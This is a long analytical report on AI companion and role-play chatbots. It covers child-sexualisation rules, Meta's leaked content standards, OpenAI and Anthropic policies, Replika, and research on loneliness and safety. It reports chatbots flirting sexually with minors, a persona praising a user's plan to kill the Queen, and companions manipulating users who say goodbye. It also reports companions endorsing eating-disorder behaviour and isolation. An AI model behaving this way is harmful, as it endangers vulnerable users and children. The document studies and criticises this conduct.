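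The Canadian rule may be too broad. In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted the novelist Yvan Godbout, whose horror version of *Hansel and Gretel* includes a scene of abuse, and ruled that the law's wording on written material was unconstitutional.

The European Union's new ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) describes it as a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of people, but it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban regulates AI systems, while criminal penalties for making or possessing abuse material come from national laws, which must meet minimum standards set by a 2011 EU directive. The directive defines the material in visual terms. If the ban uses the same definition, it does not cover text-only role-play, though member states can still criminalise it.

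### Whether role-play raises or lowers the risk to children

The most common argument for prohibition is that sexual role-play with child characters makes some users more likely to abuse a real child, and that users gain too little from it to justify even a small increase in that risk. Few people who accept the first claim would dispute the second, so the argument depends on whether the first is true.

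*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes two possible routes into offending. One is escalation, in which a person becomes used to legal adult material and moves on to something more extreme. The other is the erosion of inhibitions. Someone with an existing sexual interest in children who would otherwise have avoided offending may be drawn in because synthetic material seems safe or legal. The paper is about images and videos. Text may be less powerful than a realistic picture, but a character that replies could also make abuse feel more normal in a way that a picture does not.

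The substitution argument holds that some users would otherwise abuse a child or look for images of real abuse, that role-play satisfies the desire instead of strengthening it, and that this benefit outweighs any harm the role-play does. The Critic's *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime* quotes a popular version from a YouTube commenter, who thought that keeping offenders away from children would be "a step to a safer world to grow up in". The first premise is doubtful for many users. If someone would never have offended, role-play cannot reduce the risk they pose and might increase it.

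Both arguments could also be right about different people. Suppose, for illustration, that role-play stopped five of 10,000 users from abusing a child and led ten others to do so. The five could truthfully report that it had helped them, and a survey of users would be very unlikely to detect the net harm.

Evidence for escalation comes mostly from people who have viewed images of real abuse. In *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (2022), Insoll and colleagues anonymously surveyed 1,546 people who were searching for such images on the dark web. About 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing the images. This does not show that viewing caused the contact, because the respondents chose to take part and people already inclined to contact children may also be the ones who look for images.

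*Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined earlier studies of convicted online offenders. About one in eight had an official record of a previous contact offence, but in the smaller set of studies that used the men's own reports, about 55% admitted to one. In follow-ups of one and a half to six years, 2% were caught committing a new contact offence. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts only detected offences by men the authorities already knew about.

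The best-known evidence for substitution is *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011). Reported child sexual abuse fell after 1989, when pornography became widely available and, for some years, possessing child abuse images was legal. The authors suggested that artificial material, made without real children, might serve as a substitute. But the country was emerging from a dictatorship, and changes in policing, reporting and family life could each have affected the numbers.

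None of these studies examined text-only role-play with a chatbot. Campaigners and journalists often make stronger claims than the research supports. In its web summary, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the IWF states that AI abuse material "increases the risk of contact offending", but the wording in its full report is "may increase". CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* refers to academic research showing escalation but does not name a study.

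Caution alone cannot justify a ban, because a ban would itself put children at risk if the substitution hypothesis were true. But for the hypothesis to hold, the characters would have to help the people most likely to offend, and giving those people an unsupervised commercial chatbot is a poor way to test this. The uncertainty is a better reason for careful clinical research than for leaving the characters online.

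### The gamer's dilemma

Many people would object to these characters even if they were certain that no child would suffer as a result. The philosopher Morgan Luck showed in *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2009) that this position is hard to defend. Most people accept murdering a character in a video game because nobody actually dies. The same reasoning seems to permit simulated child sexual abuse, since no actual child is abused, yet most people who accept simulated murder reject simulated abuse. They need to find a morally relevant difference between the two or judge them alike.

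The seriousness of the real crimes does not explain why simulated abuse would be wrong if simulated murder is acceptable, because people usually consider murder at least as bad as abuse. An argument from the risk of imitation would need evidence that simulated abuse leads to real abuse more often than simulated murder leads to real murder. It would also abandon the claim that simulated abuse is wrong even if it has no such effect.

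In *Resolving the Gamer's Dilemma* (2012), Christopher Bartel argues that simulated child abuse, unlike simulated murder, is a form of child pornography and harms women by presenting inequality as erotic. Luck and Nathan Ellerby replied in 2013 that a game could include such abuse without depicting it pornographically, and that many people would still object. Bartel's argument applies more easily to companion apps than to games, because role-play on the apps is often explicit and written to arouse the user. But it relies on a social harm that is difficult to demonstrate.

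Stephanie Patridge (2011, 2013) puts more weight on what a representation means in a particular society. A racist caricature keeps its meaning even if a player insists that it is only a game, and someone who enjoys it shows a lack of concern for the people it demeans. She thinks the same is true of sexualised depictions of children. Her account can explain why people condemn the user without assuming that the user will commit a crime, but critics can ask why images of murder do not have a similarly fixed meaning for the families of victims.

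Rami Ali's *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015) argues that the two cases do not differ in principle, and that whether either is acceptable depends on context. Simulating either act may be acceptable when it serves a story, but not when the player does it for its own sake. This distinction fits chatbots well, because the same software can help a novelist write about abuse or provide a character whose only purpose is sexual gratification. In practice, however, a user who wants such a character can describe the request as help with a novel.

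Motive also matters. People who play war games mostly enjoy the skill and competition, and few of them want to kill anyone. In sexual role-play with a child persona, the imagined abuse is usually the source of the pleasure. This suggests an argument that does not depend on consequences: taking sexual pleasure in the idea of abusing a child is bad in itself, and the role-play is wrong because it expresses and indulges that attitude. The argument implies that someone who plays a murder game because he relishes the thought of murdering people is also doing something wrong, which is plausible.

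This conclusion is about morality, and a prison sentence needs further justification. People do not choose their sexual interests, and a state needs a stronger reason than disgust to punish private fantasy. This is roughly why the American Supreme Court demanded a closer link to harm. A company needs less justification to refuse to supply a sexualised child character. It can refuse simply because supplying one is wrong, and nobody goes to prison if the company is too cautious.

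## Meta's leaked chatbot rules and what other developers permit

Chatbot developers usually publish a short policy for users and keep longer instructions for the staff who train the models. In August 2025 part of Meta's longer instructions became public. Jeff Horwitz's Reuters report *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) describes an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document covered Meta's general assistant (Meta AI) and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta confirmed it was authentic.

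### What Meta's standards allowed

The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also compliment a child's attractiveness, and one of the replies marked as acceptable was addressed to a shirtless eight-year-old. A chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. But the minimum age for an Instagram account is 13, so this limit, as worded, protected only children too young to have an account and not teenage users.

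Meta's staff and contractors used the document to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. People who train a model often rate its replies, and the training then makes low-rated replies less likely. A contractor who followed these standards would have accepted a romantic reply to a child, so the training would have done little to discourage such replies. The document set a minimum standard, and it stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". It contains no evidence of how often the chatbots gave replies that only just met that standard.

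According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The number of approvals makes it hard to dismiss the examples as a mistake, although the reviewers may not have read every example in the 200-page document. Either way, the people training the chatbots had instructions that conflicted with the company's stated policy.

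Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It did not change some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the revised document.

Journalists had already found similar behaviour in the chatbots themselves. Horwitz mentions a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and a Fast Company report that some of the company's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. The passages Reuters quoted from the standards deal with child users, so removing them would not by itself have addressed the chatbots that resembled children.

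Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform producing troubling material itself is different from one letting a user post it. She thought the moral difference was clear but the legal consequences were unsettled. Meta could not describe these replies as user posts, because its own model wrote them and its staff had judged them acceptable.

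### Inquiries and changes at Meta

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. Senator Ed Markey, who had written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, argued in a new letter that Meta revised the standards only because Reuters had exposed them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

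Meta tightened its rules in stages. At the end of August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to have inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced that parents would be able to turn off their children's private chats with characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but keep the general assistant available. The assistant can also play a role when a user asks, so teenagers' protection during the suspension still depends on the assistant's own rules.

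In January 2026, internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a child-safety lawsuit against Meta became public. They show that some of the company's safety staff had objected to romantic companions before their release. Meta accused the state of presenting a misleading selection of documents.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

OpenAI (2025) publishes the Model Spec, a long document describing how its models should behave. Newer versions have replaced the one dated 27 October 2025, but it shows how a developer can make a rule hold during role-play. Each instruction has a level of authority:

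1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary, for example according to a user's age.
3. Instructions from the developer of an app.
4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override.

A developer's or user's request to play a character can override guidelines but not root rules, whatever the story. For example, a chatbot playing a pirate may swear.

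The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule and covers both fictional and real children. In the October version, it is the only category of content that the model must never produce. The model may still discuss abuse without graphic detail in an educational context, or when someone describes their own experience. The ban on erotica about adults is a system rule with exceptions for contexts such as art, and OpenAI was exploring how to relax it. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards for Teens Amid Growing Scrutiny* reports that the December 2025 revision reinforced the ban on sexual content involving minors.

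Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids the people and companies that use its models to sexualise anyone under 18. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* repeats that the ban includes fiction and role-play. The policy also bans erotic chat in general and lists incest separately, which matters for parent and sibling personas. Another clause forbids content "designed to impersonate a minor", but it concerns grooming, so it probably doesn't forbid an ordinary child character in a story.

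Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and should direct users to emergency help when a life is at risk, whatever persona a developer has chosen. OpenAI's levels of authority have a similar effect. If a user tells Ruth about chest pains, the root rule on preventing imminent harm outranks the developer's instruction to play a retired baker.

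| Developer | Sexual content involving minors | Non-sexual child characters in fiction | Romantic role-play with users under 18 | Personas of real people | When the model must break character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, including in fiction (October 2025) | Allowed, including stories about the effects of abuse (October 2025) | Immersive romantic role-play banned (December 2025); romantic language and endearments banned (August 2026) | No sexual deepfakes or disclosure of private information (October 2025) | When there is imminent danger (October 2025); teenagers also get reminders that ChatGPT is an AI (August 2026) |
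| Anthropic | Banned, including in fiction and role-play (November 2026) | No general ban (November 2026) | Erotic chat banned for all ages; products for minors must follow extra guidelines (November 2026) | Allowed as clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction, but not to mislead (November 2026) | When a user sincerely asks whether it is an AI, or a life is at risk (January 2026) |

The two companies agree most closely on sexual content involving minors. Meta's public position in August 2025 was similar, which shows how little readers can learn from a published rule about the instructions behind it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

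The rules on real people are less strict. Anthropic's exception for disclosed fiction seems to let an app imitate a famous singer without her permission, as long as users know it is an imitation and the content is not sexual. Disclosure addresses deception, but the singer may still object to being imitated.

### ChatGPT for Teens and age prediction

OpenAI has written much more detailed rules for teenage users than for child characters. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, published on 18 December 2025, sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model should put safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, be clear about what teenagers can expect of it, and treat them neither as adults nor with condescension. CDO Magazine reports that under the revision the model should also avoid immersive romantic role-play and first-person intimacy with teenagers, even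 when nothing is graphic. These limits still apply if a teenager describes the request as fictional or educational.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied these principles in a separate version of its chatbot for teenagers. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI also forbids terms of endearment. Under these rules Ruth, who calls everyone "love", could not use the word with a teenager or say that she had missed them. The teen version also reminds users to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

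These protections work only if the user is known or predicted to be a teenager. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in December 2025. It uses the user's stated age, account and behavioural signals, and age verification, according to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*. When the user's age is uncertain, the system defaults to the teen version, and adults can verify their age to leave it.

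Even an accurate system would put many adults in the teen version. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would move 90 teenagers and 45 adults into the teen version, where a third of users would then be adults. The other ten teenagers would keep the adult version. OpenAI could catch some of those ten by moving users on weaker evidence, but it would also misclassify more adults.

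A teenager misclassified as an adult may get a romantic partner that the rules were supposed to withhold, while an adult misclassified as a teenager loses some features and may have to prove his age, which can mean giving a company sensitive data. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy, for example, allows checks using a live selfie or facial geometry, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. Defaulting to the teen version is reasonable because an adult can correct the mistake, whereas a teenager who gets the adult version has little reason to report the error.

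Common Sense Media had not tested ChatGPT for Teens when it launched. In the organisation's initial assessment, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025. Torney and Radesky also point to a tension in the design, because teenagers can make ChatGPT's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, but the rules forbid it to imply that it has feelings. A lonely teenager can still become attached to a warm chatbot that follows this rule.

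People disagree about whether a teen version is better than no access at all. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers without a safe service would go to a less safe one. Some teenagers did so after losing open-ended chat on Character.AI. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, had argued in 2025 that companions are designed to create emotional dependence and are not safe for children. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Steyer objects to companions, and a teenager can get help with algebra without having a simulated boyfriend. OpenAI's rules are meant to separate these uses within one product, so their success depends on how the model behaves in long conversations, which nobody outside the company had tested at launch.

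### Four hard examples

A novelist asks for help with a chapter in which an uncle abuses his 12-year-old niece. OpenAI's October 2025 rules leave room for depicting the abuse if it is violent but not sexual, since they allow sensitive material in artistic work. If it is sexual, the model must refuse to depict it, but can offer to write about its psychological and legal consequences. It also can't improve the novelist's own draft of the sexual scene, because the exception that normally lets it edit or translate sensitive text from users doesn't cover sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's policy forbids sexualising a child in fiction. A restrained passage that makes the abuse clear without describing it might not do that, so the model still has to use some judgement.

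The strict rule prevents novelists who write seriously about child abuse, some of them survivors, from getting help with certain passages. But they can write those passages themselves and still get help with the rest of the book. A looser rule would depend on the user's purpose, which the model cannot verify, and the text would be the same whether a novelist or someone seeking sexual gratification requested it.

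A man of 35 whose mother cut off contact years ago might want a motherly character to talk to in the evenings. Neither company's rules for sexual content would prevent this unless the conversation turned sexual, in which case Anthropic's policy would forbid it as both erotic chat and incest. If he asks the model to copy his actual mother, he knows it is an imitation, so a ban on misleading people does little to protect her. She may still have an interest in whether a company stores her messages and uses them to produce affection she chose not to give. Anthropic's separate ban on using private information without permission could cover the messages, but it is unclear whether it would cover his memories of her.

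Emotional dependence is the larger worry for the man himself. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the model to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance in adults too, but this is difficult to apply to a role whose appeal is that the mother is always there. Banning parent personas would take comfort away from people who use them for a few difficult weeks, but allowing them leaves the developer to notice when someone has kept using one for years. A more sensible rule would allow the role but forbid particular behaviour, such as making him feel guilty for saying goodnight or criticising the friends he sees instead.

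**A character of unstated age.** A user might start a romance with a character whose description mentions a school and a strict father but not an age. Most character descriptions on Character.AI don't give one. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law, but its Usage Policy does not explain how to determine a fictional character's age. OpenAI's example of a forbidden request identifies the child only as a "high-school freshman", so OpenAI expects the model to infer age from context.

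How much a character's age matters depends on the request. In a story about a football match, it hardly matters and the model can carry on. In a sexual story, the model should treat serious doubt about whether a character is an adult as a reason to refuse. A rule based only on stated ages wouldn't work, because a creator could leave the number out. But treating every sign of youth as proof of childhood would block a romance between two shy university students who live with their parents. Some writers with adult characters in mind will find refusals irritating, particularly if the model won't accept a clarification. Accepting every clarification, however, would make the rule as weak as one based on stated ages, so the model also has to check whether the rest of the description fits the age the user gives.

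A 14-year-old only child asks ChatGPT to be her older brother. The published summaries of OpenAI's teen rules do not mention siblings, and nothing she has asked for is romantic. ChatGPT could presumably write a brother into a short story or help her practise a conversation. A brother who tells her every evening that he is proud of her and has been looking forward to talking would be harder to justify, because he implies feelings and encourages her to rely on him. The rules therefore seem to allow the character but rule out much of what she wanted from him.

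Anthropic leaves more of this decision to the developers who build products for children. Its Usage Policy requires them to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and Anthropic suggests further measures such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. A developer could follow all of this and still offer a chatbot that plays a child's brother. Some children would probably enjoy this without harm, and a rule against it gives them a reason to look for a brother on an app with fewer safeguards. The argument for a strict rule is that a 14-year-old may find it hard to tell when an enjoyable habit has started to replace her friends, and the developer earns more when that happens.

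A chatbot presented as a sibling can still flirt with users. PC Gamer reports that Meta's "Big sis Billie" chatbot flirted with a cognitively impaired man and gave him a fake address in New York City, and that he died after a fall while hurrying to meet it. He was an adult, so neither a teen version nor an age check would have protected him.

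## Replika and the simulated spouse

Replika, an app owned by the American company Luka, sells adults the kind of relationship that OpenAI and Character.AI now try to keep away from teenagers. A user creates one companion, chooses its name, looks and temperament, and talks to it by text or voice. Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, quotes Replika's slogan, "Always on your side", and its count of more than 42 million registered users. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, cite an estimate of only about 542,000 monthly users.

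### How a persona becomes a husband, a wife or a child

Replika's basic chat is free. A subscription, priced at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), lets a user make the companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The spouse option invites users to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. When one of them mentions "my wife", the word may simply be the name of a paid setting, but shared memories from months of conversation make it feel accurate.

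Other people begin a romance with an AI without choosing one from a menu. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old American, called Vera in the article, who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025 she and a customised version of Anthropic's Claude, named Theodore, declared their love for each other. "It just kind of happened," she said. Rules written only for companion apps would not cover a relationship like hers, because she was using a general assistant.

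Some users role-play having children with their companions. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Their AI Children Never Had to Go to School* describes a Replika user who started a simulated family with a companion in 2020 and introduced a daughter called Dawn. The chatbot played several members of the family, and in the role-play Dawn tried ice cream and developed her own preferences. The user called it a philosophical experiment. Other users discuss how to keep their fictional children consistent from one conversation to the next. No credible research shows how common these simulated families are.

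Many of these users probably regard the family as a story, but some seem to misunderstand what they are raising. The site's author overheard two women at a conference who set biology homework for their AI children and were proud of the results. The model's training had covered the biology before either "child" existed. The women could change only the persona and its stored memories, which are like the note about a driving test in Ruth's app. Companion apps encourage the mistake by inviting users to teach a companion and help it grow through levels.

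Pretending to have a daughter with a simulated spouse doesn't obviously harm anyone, though an adult who does so may find it harder to cancel the subscription. It also creates a safety problem on any app that allows sexual role-play between the user and the simulated spouse, because the same model plays both the spouse and the child, possibly in the same conversation, and has to keep sexual material away from the child.

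### The removal of erotic role-play

In early February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without telling users first. Companions that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February restore their old companions.

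De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify their tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after. People were also posting much more overall, so the share of posts that were negative is more informative. It rose from about a quarter to nearly two-fifths. The researchers found no similar rise at the same time in 2022, or after another Replika update that June.

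Posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 but remained under 1% of the total, while posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Some of the anger plainly came from customers who had lost something they had paid for. But when two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, 40 linked the sadness to the complete loss of the companion. People who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average user, and the study could not count users who cared little and closed the app without posting.

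The team also surveyed 101 people from Replika forums. Respondents felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users imagined losing various things they valued. Their expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

To test what caused the grief, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion would stay the same, while others read that it would become cold and reject them. Average mourning was about 8 in the first group and 51 in the second. It was 39 when the cold update came with an option to restore the old companion. In a final experiment, an improved companion that could love hundreds of users at once also provoked more mourning than an unchanged one.

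The researchers attribute the reaction to users' feeling that they have lost a particular individual. This fits what people wrote in 2023, although imagining a cold companion is much milder than being rejected by one you have talked to for two years. Later evidence suggests that the reaction was not limited to Replika or to sex. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that expressions of anxiety, grief and suicidal feeling in Reddit communities rose immediately after 30 disruptions on several companion platforms. Some ChatGPT users also felt that they had lost someone when GPT-5 launched.

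### The Italian order and fine

De Freitas and colleagues present the removal as Luka's response to an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 2 February 2023 the Garante told Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority Blocks AI Chatbot Replika*, a summary by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, the app asked new users only for a name, email address and gender. It did not block users who said they were minors, so children could receive sexual replies.

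The order applied only in Italy and did not require Luka to change companions elsewhere. Luka blocked Italian users and began negotiating. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the later decision that fined Luka, describes what the company offered. Luka added an age question at registration and a 24-hour delay to stop a rejected child from immediately entering a different birth date. For Italy, it also proposed a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, with the payment card as a further age check. In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on condition that Luka made a list of changes, including a clearer privacy policy and a way to report inappropriate replies.

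The fine, which the Garante announced in May 2025, was €5 million. Garante privacy's *AI*, the announcement, gives three main grounds, all concerning the app as it stood on 2 February 2023:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
- It had no means of checking ages, although it said that it excluded minors.

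The Garante also found that the newer age checks were still deficient, and it opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. Luka appealed, and the appeal is pending, according to a note on the announcement.

European data protection law gave the Garante a quick way to act against an app that talked to children about sex, but it was poorly suited to dealing with the relationship itself. The three grounds would not prevent a company with a good privacy policy and reliable age checks from rewriting an adult's simulated husband overnight.

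### The Chail case

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had joined Replika earlier that month and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion called Sarai, whom he regarded as his girlfriend. Prosecutors read some of the messages to the court. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, Sarai replied that she was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, she called this "very wise", and she later told him he could do it.

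Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making a threat to kill and to possessing an offensive weapon. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure psychiatric hospital, and a further five on licence. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had homicidal thoughts and acted on them before he lost touch with reality. Chail had previously tried to get near the royal family by applying to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards.

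The court record shows that the persona encouraged the plan, but not that it gave Chail the idea or that he would have stayed at home without it. He believed he would be reunited with Sarai after death, so she had become part of his motive as well as his confidante. A human girlfriend who heard the same things might have argued with him or called the police.

The replies make sense on the role-play view, since a devoted girlfriend in a story about a secret assassin would plausibly admire him. The model had no way to detect that a real crossbow was involved, but a named living target was reason enough to break character, and interrupting a novelist by mistake does little harm.

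### Loneliness and mood

Short-term studies of ordinary users, whose experience a criminal case cannot show, are more favourable to companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that a brief conversation with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. It also reports a week-long study in which a companion reduced loneliness throughout. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the study's 314 participants talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

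Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. These reports are worth taking seriously, but the survey covered only current users, so it cannot be used to compare those 30 with people whom the app made worse or who had stopped using it.

The benefits of longer use are less clear. Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, assigning each person a type of conversation and either voice or text. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

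*Beyond Her*, Deng and colleagues' study of an imitation of Character.AI built for research, tried to find out which users do badly. The researchers first interviewed 16 adults who used AI companions. Several described immediate comfort, and some said it lasted. One felt relieved during a chat but then realised they would rather talk to the character than to people, "and that realization feels bad". Another vented to a harsh character, became angrier, and afterwards found it easier to be blunt with people.

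For the 14-day study of 102 adults, Deng and colleagues divided participants by their initial scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety:

| Group | People | Depression score during the week of use | Depression score in the week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on all three | 57 | No notable change | Largely unchanged |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | Slight rise, not statistically significant | Largely unchanged |
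| Lonely and anxious, moderately depressed | 10 | Fell | Rose again |
| High on all three | 23 | Fell | No significant change reported |

The rise after use is the finding that would matter most to someone who loses a companion, but it comes from ten people and its statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports Z = 1.05 with p = 0.040. A Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, well within what chance would produce. The reported size of the trend fits the Z value, so the p-value is probably the mistake. If so, the study has little evidence that stopping use made anyone worse.

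The improvement during the week is also uncertain. People who score unusually high on a depression questionnaire tend to score lower the next time anyway, and the study had no comparison group. It also excluded anyone with a serious mental-health condition. The participants were saying goodbye to a character they had known for a week, often one from a game or television series, which is a weak proxy for losing a spouse of three years.

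The study found that mentors and supportive friends improved users' mood during a session in all four groups, while romantic companions had more mixed effects. Mood fell slightly among the most distressed users with romantic companions, but most of the romantic results were not statistically significant. This is a reason to test spouse personas separately, since findings about a friendly mentor may not apply to them.

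### What happens when a user says goodbye

If companions help some people in small amounts, it matters whether the apps let them stop. In the farewell study discussed earlier, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, and repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. Replika's companions responded manipulatively in 31% of cases, compared with 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no premium extras, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion can evidently be friendly without them.

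The definition of manipulation was broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might say without bad intent. Every conversation was also with a new user, so the test doesn't show how a simulated wife responds when her user says goodnight after two years together.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue.

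| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claims to exist for the user and need them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

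The hint produced almost 16 times as many messages as the polite reply (the figure in the paper's summary is up to 14 times), but the ratio is this high because people who got the polite reply sent almost no messages. People who got the hint stayed less than a minute and a half longer. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the wording caused the delay.

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 continued conversations, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. One reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough", though they had met only a quarter of an hour earlier. People would presumably find it harder to leave a persona they call their husband.

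### Tests with simulated vulnerable users

Two sets of tests from 2026 examined whether companions stay safe over several turns of conversation. Only one, by Juneja and Lomidze, tested actual apps, Replika and Character.AI. They created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the resentful worldview of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of relationships. On Replika, each simulated user had a paid account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and got to know the companion over 40 exchanges before raising a series of risky topics.

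A language model judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. The harmful replies were rarely openly hostile. About 91% of all replies supported or echoed what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. Replika told a withdrawn, depressed user "You don't need anyone else", and it supported users with eating disorders when they planned to restrict their food. It handled obvious emergencies much better, with no replies judged harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. But the judge found 31% of replies to the simulated incel's violent fantasies harmful, which suggests that Replika still had the agreeable style of Sarai's replies.

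On Character.AI, the judge rated 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. Both totals depend heavily on the judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 86.8% of a sample of 250 Replika exchanges. If 15% of that sample was harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would have scored about 85%, so the transcripts are better evidence than the percentages. They show a recurring failure in which the companion supports the user by endorsing whatever the user plans to do.

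*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Qwen, but no commercial companion apps. Each model played a companion in 1,300 situations while another model played a user who pushed it towards a particular harm, such as controlling the user or encouraging infidelity. On average, 9.8% of conversations became unsafe when the companion replied once, and 28.1% when it replied seven times. With seven replies, the rate ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

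Part of this rise occurs because seven replies give a model seven chances to fail. If each reply had carried the same independent risk as the first, more than 40% of the longer conversations would have become unsafe. The results therefore show that a test of single replies misses most failures, but not that models become less careful as a conversation continues. The rates are higher than ordinary users should expect, because the researchers chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures. The large differences between models are more useful to a company choosing one, since they suggest that an affectionate companion need not be unsafe.

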